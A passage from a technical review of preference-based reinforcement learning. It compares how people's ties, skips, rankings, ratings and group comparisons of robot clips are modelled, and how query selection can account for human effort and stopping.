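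$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With $\delta = 1$, the value used in their tests, a person calls two clips of equal value a tie 46% of the time. If the rewards differ by 3, the person calls a tie 10% of the time and picks the worse clip only 2% of the time, compared with 5% if forced to choose. In their simulations, learning from ties worked better than discarding them on three of the four tasks and made little difference on the fourth. Allowing ties also worked better than forcing a choice when the system didn't know each person's threshold. A skip button loses this information if the system discards skipped queries.

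A tie between two falls that look alike adds very little, because the reward model will usually give similar clips similar rewards anyway. It can even do harm if the falls differ in something the video doesn't show, such as joint torques, because the tie would then be evidence that the hidden difference doesn't matter. Skipping the comparison is safer, since it takes a few seconds of the person's time but adds nothing false to the data.

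When the clips conflict, the answer depends on what the person pays attention to. Suppose one clip is better by 2 on distance and the other by 1.5 on posture. If she takes both into account, she picks the first clip 62% of the time. If she only watches the posture, that falls to 18%. Merker and colleagues build this into the response model by multiplying the contribution of each feature by an attention value, $\beta_l$:

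$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l\,(\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B))}}$$

Here $\phi_l$ measures feature $l$ of a clip, $w_l$ is how much the person cares about it, and a $\beta_l$ of zero means she ignored it. The system can't determine the $\beta_l$ values from a click, so it has to assume them. Merker and colleagues assume the person pays equal attention to every feature unless the robot has told her what to focus on.

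Tie and skip buttons don't help much when one clip is better on distance and the other on posture. A tie would mean that the two advantages balance exactly, but the annotator may not have decided how to weigh them. A skip discards a comparison that could have shown how she trades distance against posture. A forced choice keeps the comparison, but if she always judges by posture alone, more answers will make the reward model more confident that distance doesn't matter instead of averaging out the error.

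A confidence rating can replace the all-or-nothing label with a number $c$. If $p$ is the predicted probability that she picks the left-hand clip, the penalty becomes

$$-\big[c \ln p + (1-c)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

and is smallest when $p = c$. An answer of "70% sure" therefore pulls the difference in reward towards $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and a tie pulls it towards zero. This makes sense for clips of nearly equal value. But she may also be unsure because she couldn't see the difference or couldn't weigh it up, and the formula treats those cases as nearly equal value too. Asking for more than a choice also takes more mental effort, as Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, point out about richer forms of feedback in general.

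### Learning from skipped queries

Instead of waiting for the person to skip a query, the system can try to predict which ones she would skip. CLARIFY does this for a fixed collection of recordings:

1. The person answers some randomly chosen queries and skips those she finds unclear.
2. A neural network gives every clip a position in an abstract space. Training pushes the two clips of an answered query apart and pulls the clips of a skipped query together. It also groups preferred clips with other preferred clips, and rejected clips with other rejected ones.
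3. The system works out at which distances she usually answers, and draws new pairs mostly from those distances.
4. From these, it picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

In the main tests, the simulated person skipped any pair whose true rewards differed by less than half the average clip's reward. CLARIFY had 47% to 76% of its queries answered, depending on the task, compared with 36% to 50% for a standard reward model. CLARIFY produced the best policies on all nine tasks, and on eight when the threshold was raised to 70% of the average clip's reward.

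But getting more queries answered doesn't guarantee a better policy. OPRL, the disagreement method whose queries the simulated person mostly skipped, still produced better policies than the standard reward model on all nine tasks, so its few answered queries were apparently very informative. The size of its lead is uncertain, because another of the paper's tables lists much higher scores for the standard model on two of those tasks. Mu and colleagues also tried choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear. Success dropped from 77.5% to 61.3% on a task where a robot arm turns a dial, and from 68% to 48.6% on a sweeping task. They suspect the queries had become too similar to each other.

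They also had people give 100 responses in each of three training runs for Walker.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Reward earned by the final policy | 421 | 266 |

Out of 100 queries, people answered roughly 55 correctly and 8 incorrectly with CLARIFY, compared with 36 correctly and 18 incorrectly with OPRL. People still answered some queries incorrectly even though they could skip them, and choosing clearer pairs improved accuracy more than it increased the number of answers. These figures are rough because each method had only three runs.

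In a separate check, people answered more often and more accurately when the true rewards of two clips were further apart, which supports the simulated person's rule. But CLARIFY has no information about why someone skipped a query. If people skip pairs that are clearly different but equally good, it will learn to avoid those pairs and lose the useful ties they could have produced.

### What simulated mistakes leave out

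Most of the evidence on selection rules comes from simulated people, so it matters what kinds of mistakes they make. The best-known set comes from *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by the researchers behind PEBBLE and a colleague. Each simulated person starts from a known reward function and departs from perfect answers in some way:

- A noisy one chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a setting for how consistent the choices are.
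- A short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of a clip, by multiplying the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.
- One that skips gives no answer if even the better clip earns very little.
- One that makes mistakes flips the answer with a fixed probability, however obvious the choice.

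*RIME* (2024), which tests a learning method on these simulated people, also lists one that declares a tie whenever the two totals are close.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, reports that two existing methods did well on the benchmark only when the answers contained no errors, and got much worse as the answers became more random. This is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated people who make no mistakes, such as those of Botros and Liu and their colleagues.

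The rules capture some real behaviour. The short-sighted person would undervalue a clip of Walker staying upright for half a step and then falling. The one that skips would refuse to compare two early falls but would always compare two excellent walks, however similar they were.

But every rule uses only the rewards, not what the clips look like. If two clips look the same but have very different rewards, the simulated person will usually get the answer right, while a real one would have to guess. If a crawl and a half-step have the same total reward, the simulated person finds them exactly as hard to compare as two copies of the same fall. None of the rules covers someone who ignores one feature entirely. The chance of a mistake is also the same on the first query as on the five-hundredth, so the benchmark can't show what happens when people get tired or change their minds about what good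 walking is.

### Information gain depends on the response model

Bıyık and colleagues claim that information gain leads to easy questions without a separate measure of ease, but this depends on the response model. The formula subtracts the randomness that the response model predicts in the person's answer. If the model assumes that she never makes mistakes, there is nothing to subtract, and the rule picks the question whose answer is least predictable. The question "24.9 or 25.1 mph?" then gets the top score again.

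Nadagouda and colleagues think that the usual response model also goes wrong at the other extreme. They argue that people answer unreliably when two options are too similar, but also when they are so different that there is no common ground for comparing them. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the squared distances of the two options from what the person ideally wants. The usual model, applied to distances, depends on $k(d_B - d_A)$, where $k$ is a constant. It predicts that her answers become more reliable as the gap grows. Their version divides the gap by a measure of how far away both options are:

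$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}$$

The constant $\sigma_0$ sets how noisy the answers are. Suppose the passenger's ideal merging speed is equally likely to be 22 or 28 mph. For $k = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.5$, the table shows how often she would pick the speed closer to her ideal and the resulting information gain in bits.

| Question | Usual model: right answers | Gain | Nadagouda and colleagues: right answers | Gain |
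|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 53% | 0.003 | 55% | 0.006 |
| 22.5 or 27.5 mph | 95% | 0.725 | 88% | 0.468 |
| 5 or 45 mph | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 69% | 0.106 |

Maximising information gain rules out the first question under both models. Under the usual model, it selects the choice between merging at 5 mph and at 45 mph, though neither speed is close to what she wants. Under the other model, it selects the sensible question in the middle, even though the formula for information gain is the same. If $k$ were 10 instead of 0.1, even the first question would have an information gain of almost one bit under the usual model.

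The Info-Synth method constructs the best pair directly instead of scoring every pair in a pool. It places the two options on either side of the current best estimate of what the person wants, along the direction in which that estimate is least certain, then searches for the best distance between them. If the system can only show existing items, the method finds pairs close to this ideal one and calculates their information gain.

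When tuning a simulated wheeled robot's controller, the robot followed the desired path more accurately with Info-Synth than with random queries or a search through a pool of candidates. On Reddit summaries, Info-Synth predicted one randomly chosen user's preferences about as well as an exhaustive search did, and it chose queries much faster. On artificial data, it clearly beat an earlier way of constructing queries when the noise setting was 0.1, but not when it was 0.001. Nadagouda and colleagues admit that this last comparison is imperfect because the earlier method was built for a different response model.

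These tests measured speed and accuracy. They didn't test whether people struggle to compare very different options, and the formula doesn't quite describe that problem either. In the model, a person's answer becomes less reliable when both options are far from her ideal. If one option is exactly what she wants, her answer is as reliable as the model allows, however different the other option is.

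Neither response model covers clips that differ in value but look the same. Suppose two hypotheses predict opposite choices with 95% confidence. The calculated gain is 0.714 bits, so the system is likely to request the comparison. If the person can't see the difference, she guesses, and the real gain is zero. The system still assigns 95% probability to one hypothesis, which will be the wrong one half the time.

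Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the response model limits their approach, and suggest fitting a model to each user. They also suggest giving the person's uncertainty more weight in the formula, or favouring pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Favouring such pairs should help when features conflict, but not if the person can't see the feature that differs.

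## How many candidates should be shown, and should people compare, rank or rate them?

The selection rules so far have mostly picked two clips for a person to compare. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation. A system can get more information from one request by asking the person to pick the best of several clips, rank them, or score each one. But they then have more to watch and remember, so fewer requests don't necessarily mean less work.

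### What each answer implies

Suppose Walker has produced four clips that are easy to tell apart: in one it takes a step, and in the others it crawls, kneels or falls. The system could ask the person to do any of the following:

- **Choose between two.** If she prefers the step to the crawl, the reward model should give the step a higher total. Her answer contains nothing about the other two clips.
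- **Choose the best of four.** If she picks the step, it should score higher than each of the others. Their order remains unknown.
- **Rank all four.** The reward model should put the clips in the same order as she does.
- **Rate each clip alone,** say from 1 to 5. The system can train the reward model to predict the rating itself, for example by minimising the squared difference between the two.

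Only the ratings fix the absolute level of the reward. If the system added 10 to every clip's total reward, the reward model would fit her choices and rankings just as well, but it would no longer fit her ratings. Ratings also show how much better one clip is than another. The gap between a 5 and a 2 is larger than the gap between a 5 and a 4, but a ranking would record only which clip in each pair is better.

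The same mathematics can cover all four requests. Metz and colleagues describe a framework by Jeon and colleagues that treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are clips, and in a rating, they are the numbers on the scale.

### A ranking as repeated choices

The Bradley–Terry model extends naturally to more than two clips. The probability that the person picks clip $A_1$ as the best of $K$ is

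$$P(A_1 \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{R(A_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R(A_j)}}$$

For rankings, the usual response model is Plackett–Luce. It assumes that the person picks the best clip, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and carries on until one is left. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these choices:

$$P(A_1 \succ A_2 \succ \dots \succ A_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{R(A_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(A_j)}}$$

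If the reward model gives totals of 3 for the step, 2 for the crawl, 1 for the kneel and 0 for the fall, she picks the step first with probability 0.64, then the crawl from the remaining three with probability 0.67, then the kneel over the fall with probability 0.73. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.31 for the whole ranking. With only two clips, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Near-copies can distort the learned reward when a system shows more than two clips at once. Suppose a step and a crawl both have a total of 2, so the model predicts that she picks each half the time. If the system adds a second, almost identical crawl, the model gives each clip a probability of one third. A real person who can't tell the crawls apart will probably still pick the step about half the time. To fit those answers, the reward model would have to raise the step's total from 2 to about 2.69,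 although her opinion of it hasn't changed. A system that shows several clips at once therefore has an extra reason to avoid near-copies.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that people are as careful about the bottom of a ranking as about the top. If the four clips are one crawl and three similar falls, a person can easily put the crawl first, but she will order the falls almost at random. If she picks only the best clip, the system still learns that she prefers the crawl to each of the three falls, and it doesn't have to learn from her guesses about the order of the falls.

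### How much is in an answer?

The table gives the maximum information each kind of answer can provide. An answer reaches this maximum only if all possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes.

| Request | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Pairs it puts in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the best of four | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank four | 24 | 4.58 | 6 |
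| Rate four, from 1 to 5 | 625 | 9.29 | 0 to 6 |

The figure for ratings is the least realistic. At the start of Walker's training, a person might well give nearly every clip a 1, and those ratings would contain almost no information. Ratings also produce many ties. Someone who rates 200 clips on a five-point scale must give at least 40 the same score.

A ranking of four clips puts six pairs in order, but these six comparisons aren't independent, because the order of some pairs often determines the order of the rest. Six separate yes-or-no answers could come out in 64 ways. Only 24 of these are rankings, and the other 40 contain a loop, such as preferring clip A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the system trains on all six pairs as though the person had judged each one separately, it treats at most 4.58 bits of evidence as up to 6 bits and becomes too confident.

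A lapse of attention can also make several pairs in a ranking wrong, whereas in separate comparisons it affects only one. If she looks away during the step and ranks that clip last, three of the six pairs are wrong. In a ranking of 20 clips, the same mistake would make 19 pairs wrong.

Plackett–Luce avoids the double counting because it gives the whole ranking a single probability, but this may not matter much in practice. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compared both ways of training on ranked lists, and splitting the lists into pairs worked better in most cases. This may be partly because the lists contained many ties, which the basic Plackett–Luce formula doesn't allow for.

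*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) points out that earlier performance guarantees for multiple comparisons and rankings don't improve, and can even get worse, as people are asked for more feedback. But a guarantee only limits how badly a method can do, so a weak one doesn't mean that the method performs badly.

### What a person can keep in mind

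In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the capacity of working memory at about four "chunks", or meaningful units. Four clips might fit if each were one chunk, but a clip of a walking robot may take up several. If the person remembers how far the robot went, how upright it was and how it ended up, two clips could already be too many. The limit matters less if the person can replay the clips, although replaying takes time.

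Ranking four clips takes several judgements. An efficient method is to compare two, then find the right place for the third, and then for the fourth. This takes about 4.7 comparisons on average, so the 4.58 bits in a ranking come to roughly one bit per comparison, the same as the maximum for an ordinary pair. Ranking does save watching time, since five separate pairs would contain ten clips and the ranking has only four. If the person has to replay clips to remember them, some of that saving is lost.

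The order of the clips may also affect the answer. Someone who watches four clips may remember the last one best, or rate a mediocre crawl too highly because it came after three falls. Shuffling the clips stops the order from favouring the same clip every time, but it doesn't make any single answer more accurate.

With ratings, the person only has to think about one clip at a time, but she has to keep her standard steady. Suppose she gives the first crawl a 5 because everything before it was a fall. An hour later Walker takes proper steps, and she gives those a 5 as well. Crawling and walking now have the same rating, although she would immediately choose the walk if she saw them together. Repeated training makes this worse because her standard is likely to rise as the behaviours improve. The system could occasionally repeat an old clip to check for drift, but each check requires another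 rating.

### Building a ranking from pairs

The system can also build the ranking itself while the person compares only two clips at a time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues do this with a method called SeqRank in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that people find it hard to remember several trajectories at once and pick the best.

Normally each query uses two new clips, so 20 queries use 40. SeqRank reuses one clip from an earlier query and adds a new one, so 20 queries use 21. In the *sequential* version, the person compares each new clip with the one just before it. In the *root* version, she compares it with the best clip so far. The system then infers other preferences from her answers. For example, if she prefers the crawl to the kneel and the kneel to the fall, it infers that she prefers the crawl to the fall.

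How many extra pairs this gives depends on luck. If the root version shows the fall, kneel, crawl and step in that order, each new clip wins, and three answers put all six pairs in order. If the step comes first, it wins every time, and the order of the other three remains unknown. For $M$ clips in random order, the expected number of pairs is

$$2\left(M - \sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With 21 clips, this gives about 35 pairs from 20 answers, or 1.7 pairs per answer. The ratio approaches 2 in longer runs, compared with 1.39 for the sequential version.

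In the root version, the best clip so far gets harder to beat, so the answers become easier to predict. If the clips come in random order, the 20th has a 1 in 20 chance of being better than all 19 before it, and the answer provides about 0.29 bits of information. Even so, the root version did best in every test that Hwang and colleagues reported. The table gives averages over five simulated walking and running tasks and six simulated robot-arm tasks, followed by results for a physical arm that places a block and for a user study.

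| | Separate pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running: reward | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Simulated arm: success rate | 66% | 67% | 82% |
| Physical arm: success rate | 34% | 41% | 51% |
| User satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 3.93 |

In the simulations, a program answered without mistakes, and each task needed between 200 and 40,000 answers. Nearly two thirds of the root version's gain in walking and running came from one four-legged robot, whose reward rose from 354 to 729 but varied a lot between runs.

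Of the 35 participants in the user study, five trained a running robot from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 adjusted an already trained one with 20. When training from scratch, the root version earned 47.7% more reward than separate pairs. Participants found it convenient to compare new clips with their favourite, which makes sense because they already knew one of the two. The satisfaction score covers both satisfaction and stress, so it doesn't measure mental effort separately. People may also have been happier with the root version because their robot learned more.

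### Longer lists

Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, builds a fuller ranking:

1. The system starts a list with one random clip.
2. It draws a new clip, and the person compares it with one in the middle of the list.
3. If the new clip is better, the search continues in the upper half, and if it is worse, in the lower half. If the two are equally good, the new clip joins the other one's group.
4. The search repeats until the clip has a place, and then the next clip follows.

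Each answer halves the part of the list where a new clip could belong, so placing a clip in a list of 15 levels takes at most four comparisons. Longer lists require more comparisons per clip, so LiRE starts a new list after 100 answers by default.

Choi and colleagues used 500 answers to place about 237 clips in five lists, which produced over 5,600 pairs, including ties. That is 11.3 pairs per answer, compared with 2.2 for SeqRank. Much of the information in these pairs overlaps. An answer of better, worse or equal contains at most 1.58 bits, so the 500 answers contain at most 792 bits in total.

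Choi and colleagues attribute LiRE's advantage to information about the strength of preferences. If a list runs from fall to crawl to step, the fall loses to both other clips and the step beats both, so training pushes the rewards for the fall and the step furthest apart. When every clip appears in only one pair, nothing connects the pairs on a common scale. The search may also help because the result of comparing a new clip with one in the middle of the list is hard to predict, and the system can choose that comparison without estimating uncertainty.

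They also changed the response model, replacing $e^{R}$ in the Bradley–Terry formula with $R$ and keeping all rewards positive. The table gives success rates that separate the effects of the two changes on three robot-arm tasks, with 500 simulated answers and six training runs each.

| | Close a box | Turn a dial | Pull a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, usual model | 10% | 50% | 51% |
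| Ranked lists, usual model | 23% | 66% | 58% |
| Separate pairs, new model | 11% | 77% | 70% |
| Ranked lists, new model | 52% | 79% | 96% |

The new response model accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the dial task, but the box-closing task needed both changes. Across eight tasks, LiRE succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 62% for SeqRank with the same response model. The exception was a sweeping task, where separate pairs with the usual model did slightly better with 500 answers and clearly better with 1,000 (91% against 76%).

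Longer lists generally helped. On the lever task, success rose from 70% with separate pairs to 99% when all 500 answers went into one list, even though that list contained far fewer clips than the pairs did.

LiRE also worked well when some answers were randomly wrong. On the lever task, it did better with 30% of the answers flipped than separate pairs did with none flipped, when both used the new response model. This is somewhat surprising, because if an early answer sends a clip to the wrong part of the list, later answers can only place it within that part. But these mistakes were independent of each other, unlike those of someone who always ignores posture.

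A bigger problem is that people may not have one consistent order. A person might prefer the crawl to the kneel because it goes further, the kneel to a short stumble because it looks more controlled, and the stumble to the crawl because it is upright. LiRE would still put these clips in a single list, in an order that depends on which comparisons it happened to ask for. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future work could build a separate list for each quality.

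LiRE also depends on the person noticing small differences between clips. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the simulated person called two clips equal if their rewards differed by less than a set threshold. When they doubled that threshold, LiRE did no better than separate pairs on a button-pressing task.

They also tested LiRE on that task with human answers, all from one of the researchers, who gave 200 for each method. With the new response model, the arm succeeded 91% of the time with LiRE, 74% with SeqRank and 43% with separate pairs. The differences are large, but someone who helped develop the method probably knew what to look for and may well be more consistent than an ordinary user.

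Researchers still need to choose clips carefully when they use ranked lists. When Choi and colleagues chose new clips for the lists by ensemble disagreement, results improved on two tasks and got worse on a third. They suspect the system picked too many similar clips that were hard to tell apart.

### Comparing one group with another

Another way to get more information from each click is to ask people to compare two groups of behaviours instead of two single behaviours. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Promptable Behaviors* with a simulated robot that looks for objects in a house. The robot's policy takes weights for five goals, such as speed, safety and exploration, and changing the weights changes its behaviour without retraining. The system therefore only has to learn which weights suit each user.

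In the group comparison, the person sees two groups of clips, each produced with a different set of weights, and picks the group she prefers. The answer rules out a region of unlikely weights. Showing several clips per group should reduce the effect of luck, since even a cautious robot might bump into a chair in a single clip. The larger groupwise comparisons in visual interfaces, covered later, turn the answer into pairs of individual clips instead.

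Hwang and colleagues report that group comparison is 17.8% more effective than pairwise comparison. To measure this, they collected answers for five situations, such as finding an object quietly while a child sleeps, and used the answers to predict the weights. The robot then produced a trajectory for each situation. Evaluators read a description of one situation and chose between the trajectory made for it and one made for a different situation. The *win rate* is how often they chose the trajectory made for the situation they had read about, so guessing would score 0.5.

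| Request | Answers | Clips shown | Win rate | Similarity to experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clip against one | 50 | 100 | 0.552 | 0.358 |
| Two clips against two | 25 | 100 | 0.650 | 0.935 |
| Five clips against five | 10 | 100 | 0.588 | 0.862 |

The 17.8% is a relative increase, from 0.552 to 0.650, which is about 10 percentage points. The pairwise result was close to guessing, so it was easy to beat. A single written instruction, which ChatGPT turned into weights, scored 0.600, higher than both the 50 pairwise comparisons and the groups of five.

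In the last column, the similarity (1 is a perfect match) reached only 0.897 with 500 ordinary pairs, below the result from 25 comparisons of two clips with two. But the two methods also calculated the weights differently, so group size may not explain the whole gap.

All three requests showed 100 clips, so grouping them reduced the number of clicks but not the amount of watching, unless people skipped some clips. Under fairly idealised assumptions, the theory requires at least five clips per group to keep the risk of ruling out the right weights below 5%. In practice, asking more questions with groups of two worked better than using groups of five, which gave the system only 10 answers to learn from.

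### When a larger set is worth the effort

Whether to ask people to judge more than two clips at once depends mostly on how long they take to answer. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed about 4 seconds to compare two clips of one or two seconds each. To give more bits per second than those comparisons, choosing the best of four would have to take less than 8 seconds, and ranking four less than about 18. Watching four two-second clips one after another already takes 8 seconds, so choosing the best can't be quick enough, but ranking them might be if the person doesn't have to replay much.

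Choosing the best of four clips also gives no more information per clip watched than choosing between two, since both give half a bit. Choosing from three would give slightly more, at 0.53 bits, and choosing from eight would give less, at 0.38. Best-of-many choices make more sense when the person can take in all the options at a glance, or when one clip clearly stands out.

Ranking saves more viewing time when clips are longer. With 30-second clips, five pairs take five minutes to watch, while four clips to rank take two. But the person has to remember more, so a ranking is only worthwhile if a still image or a drawn path is enough to remind her what happened in each clip. Written answers stay on the screen, which makes rankings more practical for language models.

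For a full ranking, the clips also have to differ enough for the person to tell which is better, and she has to judge them all by the same standard. Early in Walker's training, she would mostly be putting falls in a random order. When some clips show more distance and others show better posture, she may change her standard halfway through. Pairs are safer in both cases because she can skip the ones she can't judge.

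For short videos and a single annotator, SeqRank and LiRE offer the better compromise, because the person compares two clips at a time and the system still gets a ranking. But each question depends on the previous answer, so the questions can't be asked at the same time. Choi and colleagues note that when many people can work in parallel, separate pairs may be faster to collect, even if the system needs more of them.

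## How can human effort be counted when choosing what to ask?

If effort is measured by the number of queries, a four-second choice between two clips counts the same as a ranking that takes half a minute. This measure also leaves out the time people spend waiting for queries. When people taught the Fetch robot with a demonstration and 15 comparisons, Bıyık and colleagues' system needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes in total. Many participants found the alternative, giving five demonstrations with a keyboard, hard. But participants didn't rate the comparison method as significantly easier, and several complained about the waits.

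The time needed to watch a query is easy to predict from the length of its clips. Thinking time is harder to predict, because it depends on how closely matched the clips are and on who is judging them. Fatigue depends on what the person has already done that day. Information gain accounts for only part of this effort, because it gives a low score to pairs that the person would answer at random, but not to pairs that she would answer correctly after thinking for a long time.

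### Two ways to charge for time

Let $g(Q)$ be the information gain of query $Q$ in bits, and $t(Q)$ the time it takes in seconds. One rule picks the query with the most information per second:

$$\max_Q \frac{g(Q)}{t(Q)}$$

The other sets a price on the person's time, $\lambda$, in bits per second, and subtracts the cost from the gain:

$$\max_Q \big[g(Q) - \lambda\, t(Q)\big]$$

The table applies both rules to three invented queries, with a price of 0.05 bits per second.

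| Query | Gain (bits) | Time (seconds) | Bits per second | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair | 0.53 | 5 | 0.106 | 0.28 |
| Hard pair | 0.60 | 12 | 0.050 | 0.00 |
| Ranking of four | 1.60 | 20 | 0.080 | 0.60 |

A system that counts queries would choose the ranking, or the hard pair if it could only show pairs. A system that maximises bits per second would choose the easy pair, and one that subtracts human effort from the information gained would again choose the ranking.

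Choosing queries by bits per second makes sense when the person has a fixed amount of time and the pool contains plenty of good queries. In one minute she could answer 12 easy pairs, for up to 6.4 bits, or do three rankings, for up to 4.8 bits. But this only works if the 12 pairs are about different things. If the pool has one easy pair and 11 near-copies of it, the system should ask about that pair once, then move on to the ranking.

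Subtraction is better when there is no fixed session and the person has other things to do. A household robot that interrupts its owner for a single question should consider whether the answer is worth the interruption, and a longer question may well be the better choice. The best choice depends on how many bits are subtracted for each second of the person's time. In the example, the ranking is best below about 0.071 bits per second, the easy pair is best between 0.071 and 0.106, and no question is worth asking above 0.106.

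The two rules agree when $\lambda$ equals the best rate available, which here is 0.106 bits per second. The easy pair then scores zero and the other two score below zero. Dividing by time therefore amounts to assuming that the person would otherwise spend her time on more questions as good as the best one.

Waiting time can also change which query is best. If each of the three queries took an extra 45 seconds to generate while the person waited, the easy pair would fall to 0.011 bits per second and the ranking to 0.025, so the ranking would be the best choice under both rules. But if a query had to yield at least 0.05 bits per second to be worth asking, none of the three would qualify. A system can avoid this delay by preparing the next question while the person answers the current one.

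### When to stop asking

The first rule doesn't determine when a system should stop asking, because any question with some information gain has a positive score. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a cost $c(Q)$ for each question. This cost could represent the time needed to answer, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The system asks the question with the highest value of $g(Q) - c(Q)$ and stops when that value is negative.

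To see why, suppose the best score available now is $s$, which is below zero, and the system considers asking $k$ more questions anyway. If $y_j$ is the answer to question $Q_j$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward function, the total information gain is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} I(\theta; y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} I(\theta; y_j)$$

Here $I$ is the expected information gain. The left side counts what each answer adds to the ones before it, and the right side counts each answer as if it came first. The left side can't be larger because answers overlap. On average, a question is worth less once the system has the answers to others. Subtracting the costs gives

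$$\text{total gain} - \text{total cost} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[g(Q_j) - c(Q_j)\big] \;\le\; k\,s \;<\; 0$$

So the $k$ questions would take more effort than they are worth. If the best score is zero or higher, that one question is expected to be worth at least the effort it takes, so there is no reason to stop yet. With the effort values in the table, the easy pair is worth asking until its gain drops below 0.25 bits, and the ranking until its gain drops below 1 bit.

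The proof assumes that the system fixes its later questions in advance. In practice it would choose each question after seeing the previous answers, and the rule can then stop it too early. Suppose a person cares about either Walker's speed or its posture, with equal probability. The system can ask which one she cares about, for a gain of 1 bit. It can also ask how fast Walker should go or how upright it should be, each with two equally likely answers. If she answers at random about the quality she doesn't care about, each of these questions is worth 0.5 bits on average. With costs of 1.1 bits for the first question and 0.6 for each of the others, all three have a score of −0.1, so the system stops. But if it asked the first question, it would know which of the other two to ask next, and that answer would be worth 1 bit. The two answers together would provide 2 bits at a cost of 1.7.

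Adaptive submodularity would rule out such cases, because it means no set of answers can make a later question more valuable. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 article that information gain lacks this property. They say this limits what they can guarantee about choosing one question at a time, but they keep the stopping rule.

The proof also assumes that the cost of asking doesn't fall from one question to the next. That is reasonable if the cost represents tiredness or repetition, but less so if it represents interruption. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), in which a robot tries to work out what its human partner is doing, sets a high cost just after each question and lowers it steadily to a minimum. The robot asks again when its uncertainty about the goal is greater than the cost multiplied by the logarithm of the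 number of possible goals. With eight goals, that logarithm is 3 bits, which is also the maximum uncertainty, so if the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold falls from 2.7 bits to 0.9. A robot with 1.5 bits of uncertainty would ask once two thirds of the waiting period had passed, whereas under Bıyık and colleagues' rule it would have stopped asking permanently.

New behaviours cause a similar problem. When Walker's policy improves, the next pool may contain clips worth asking about even if the last pool had none. So in a training loop, it makes more sense to pause questions until the next pool arrives than to stop asking altogether.

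Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated people, giving a lower cost to pairs that differ mainly in one feature. The cost included a constant, which they tuned on 100 simulated people so that questions would end around when learning levelled off. They then applied the average constant to 100 others. The system stopped close to where the total gain minus the total cost was highest, both with these costs and when every query had the same cost. This is evidence that the rule works when the costs are right, but the tests didn't measure whether the costs matched anyone's effort or whether a real person would have wanted to stop there.

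### Choosing the type of question

Human effort matters more when a system can choose between types of question, because the effort required varies more. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets a robot choose whether to ask a person to demonstrate a behaviour, correct one, pick the better of two, or say whether a single one is good enough.

To compare types of question, the method treats every answer as a choice, much as Jeon and colleagues' framework does. Someone who gives a demonstration, for example, has in effect rejected every other trajectory the robot could have taken. The set of possible trajectories may be infinite, so the system uses a random sample. It then finds the most informative question of each type, divides its information gain by the logarithm of that type's cost, and asks the question with the highest result. The costs were 20 for a demonstration, 15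 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. Fitzgerald and colleagues present these values as an example of how to include costs, not as measurements.

The logarithm understates the effort that demanding questions take. A demonstration takes four times as much effort as a yes-or-no judgement (20 units against 5), but the robot prefers it if it provides more than about 1.9 times as much information. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of effort. Suppose the demonstration would provide 0.8 bits and the judgement 0.4. The scores are then 0.27 and 0.25, so the robot asks for the demonstration. If the designer counts effort in units twice as large, the scores become 0.35 and 0.44, and the robot asks for the judgement. Dividing by the effort itself would favour the judgement in both cases.

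Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza, with up to 20 queries each. When all query types were counted as equal effort, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. On the problem where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching. When each query type was counted at its assigned effort instead, the robot asked more yes-or-no questions.

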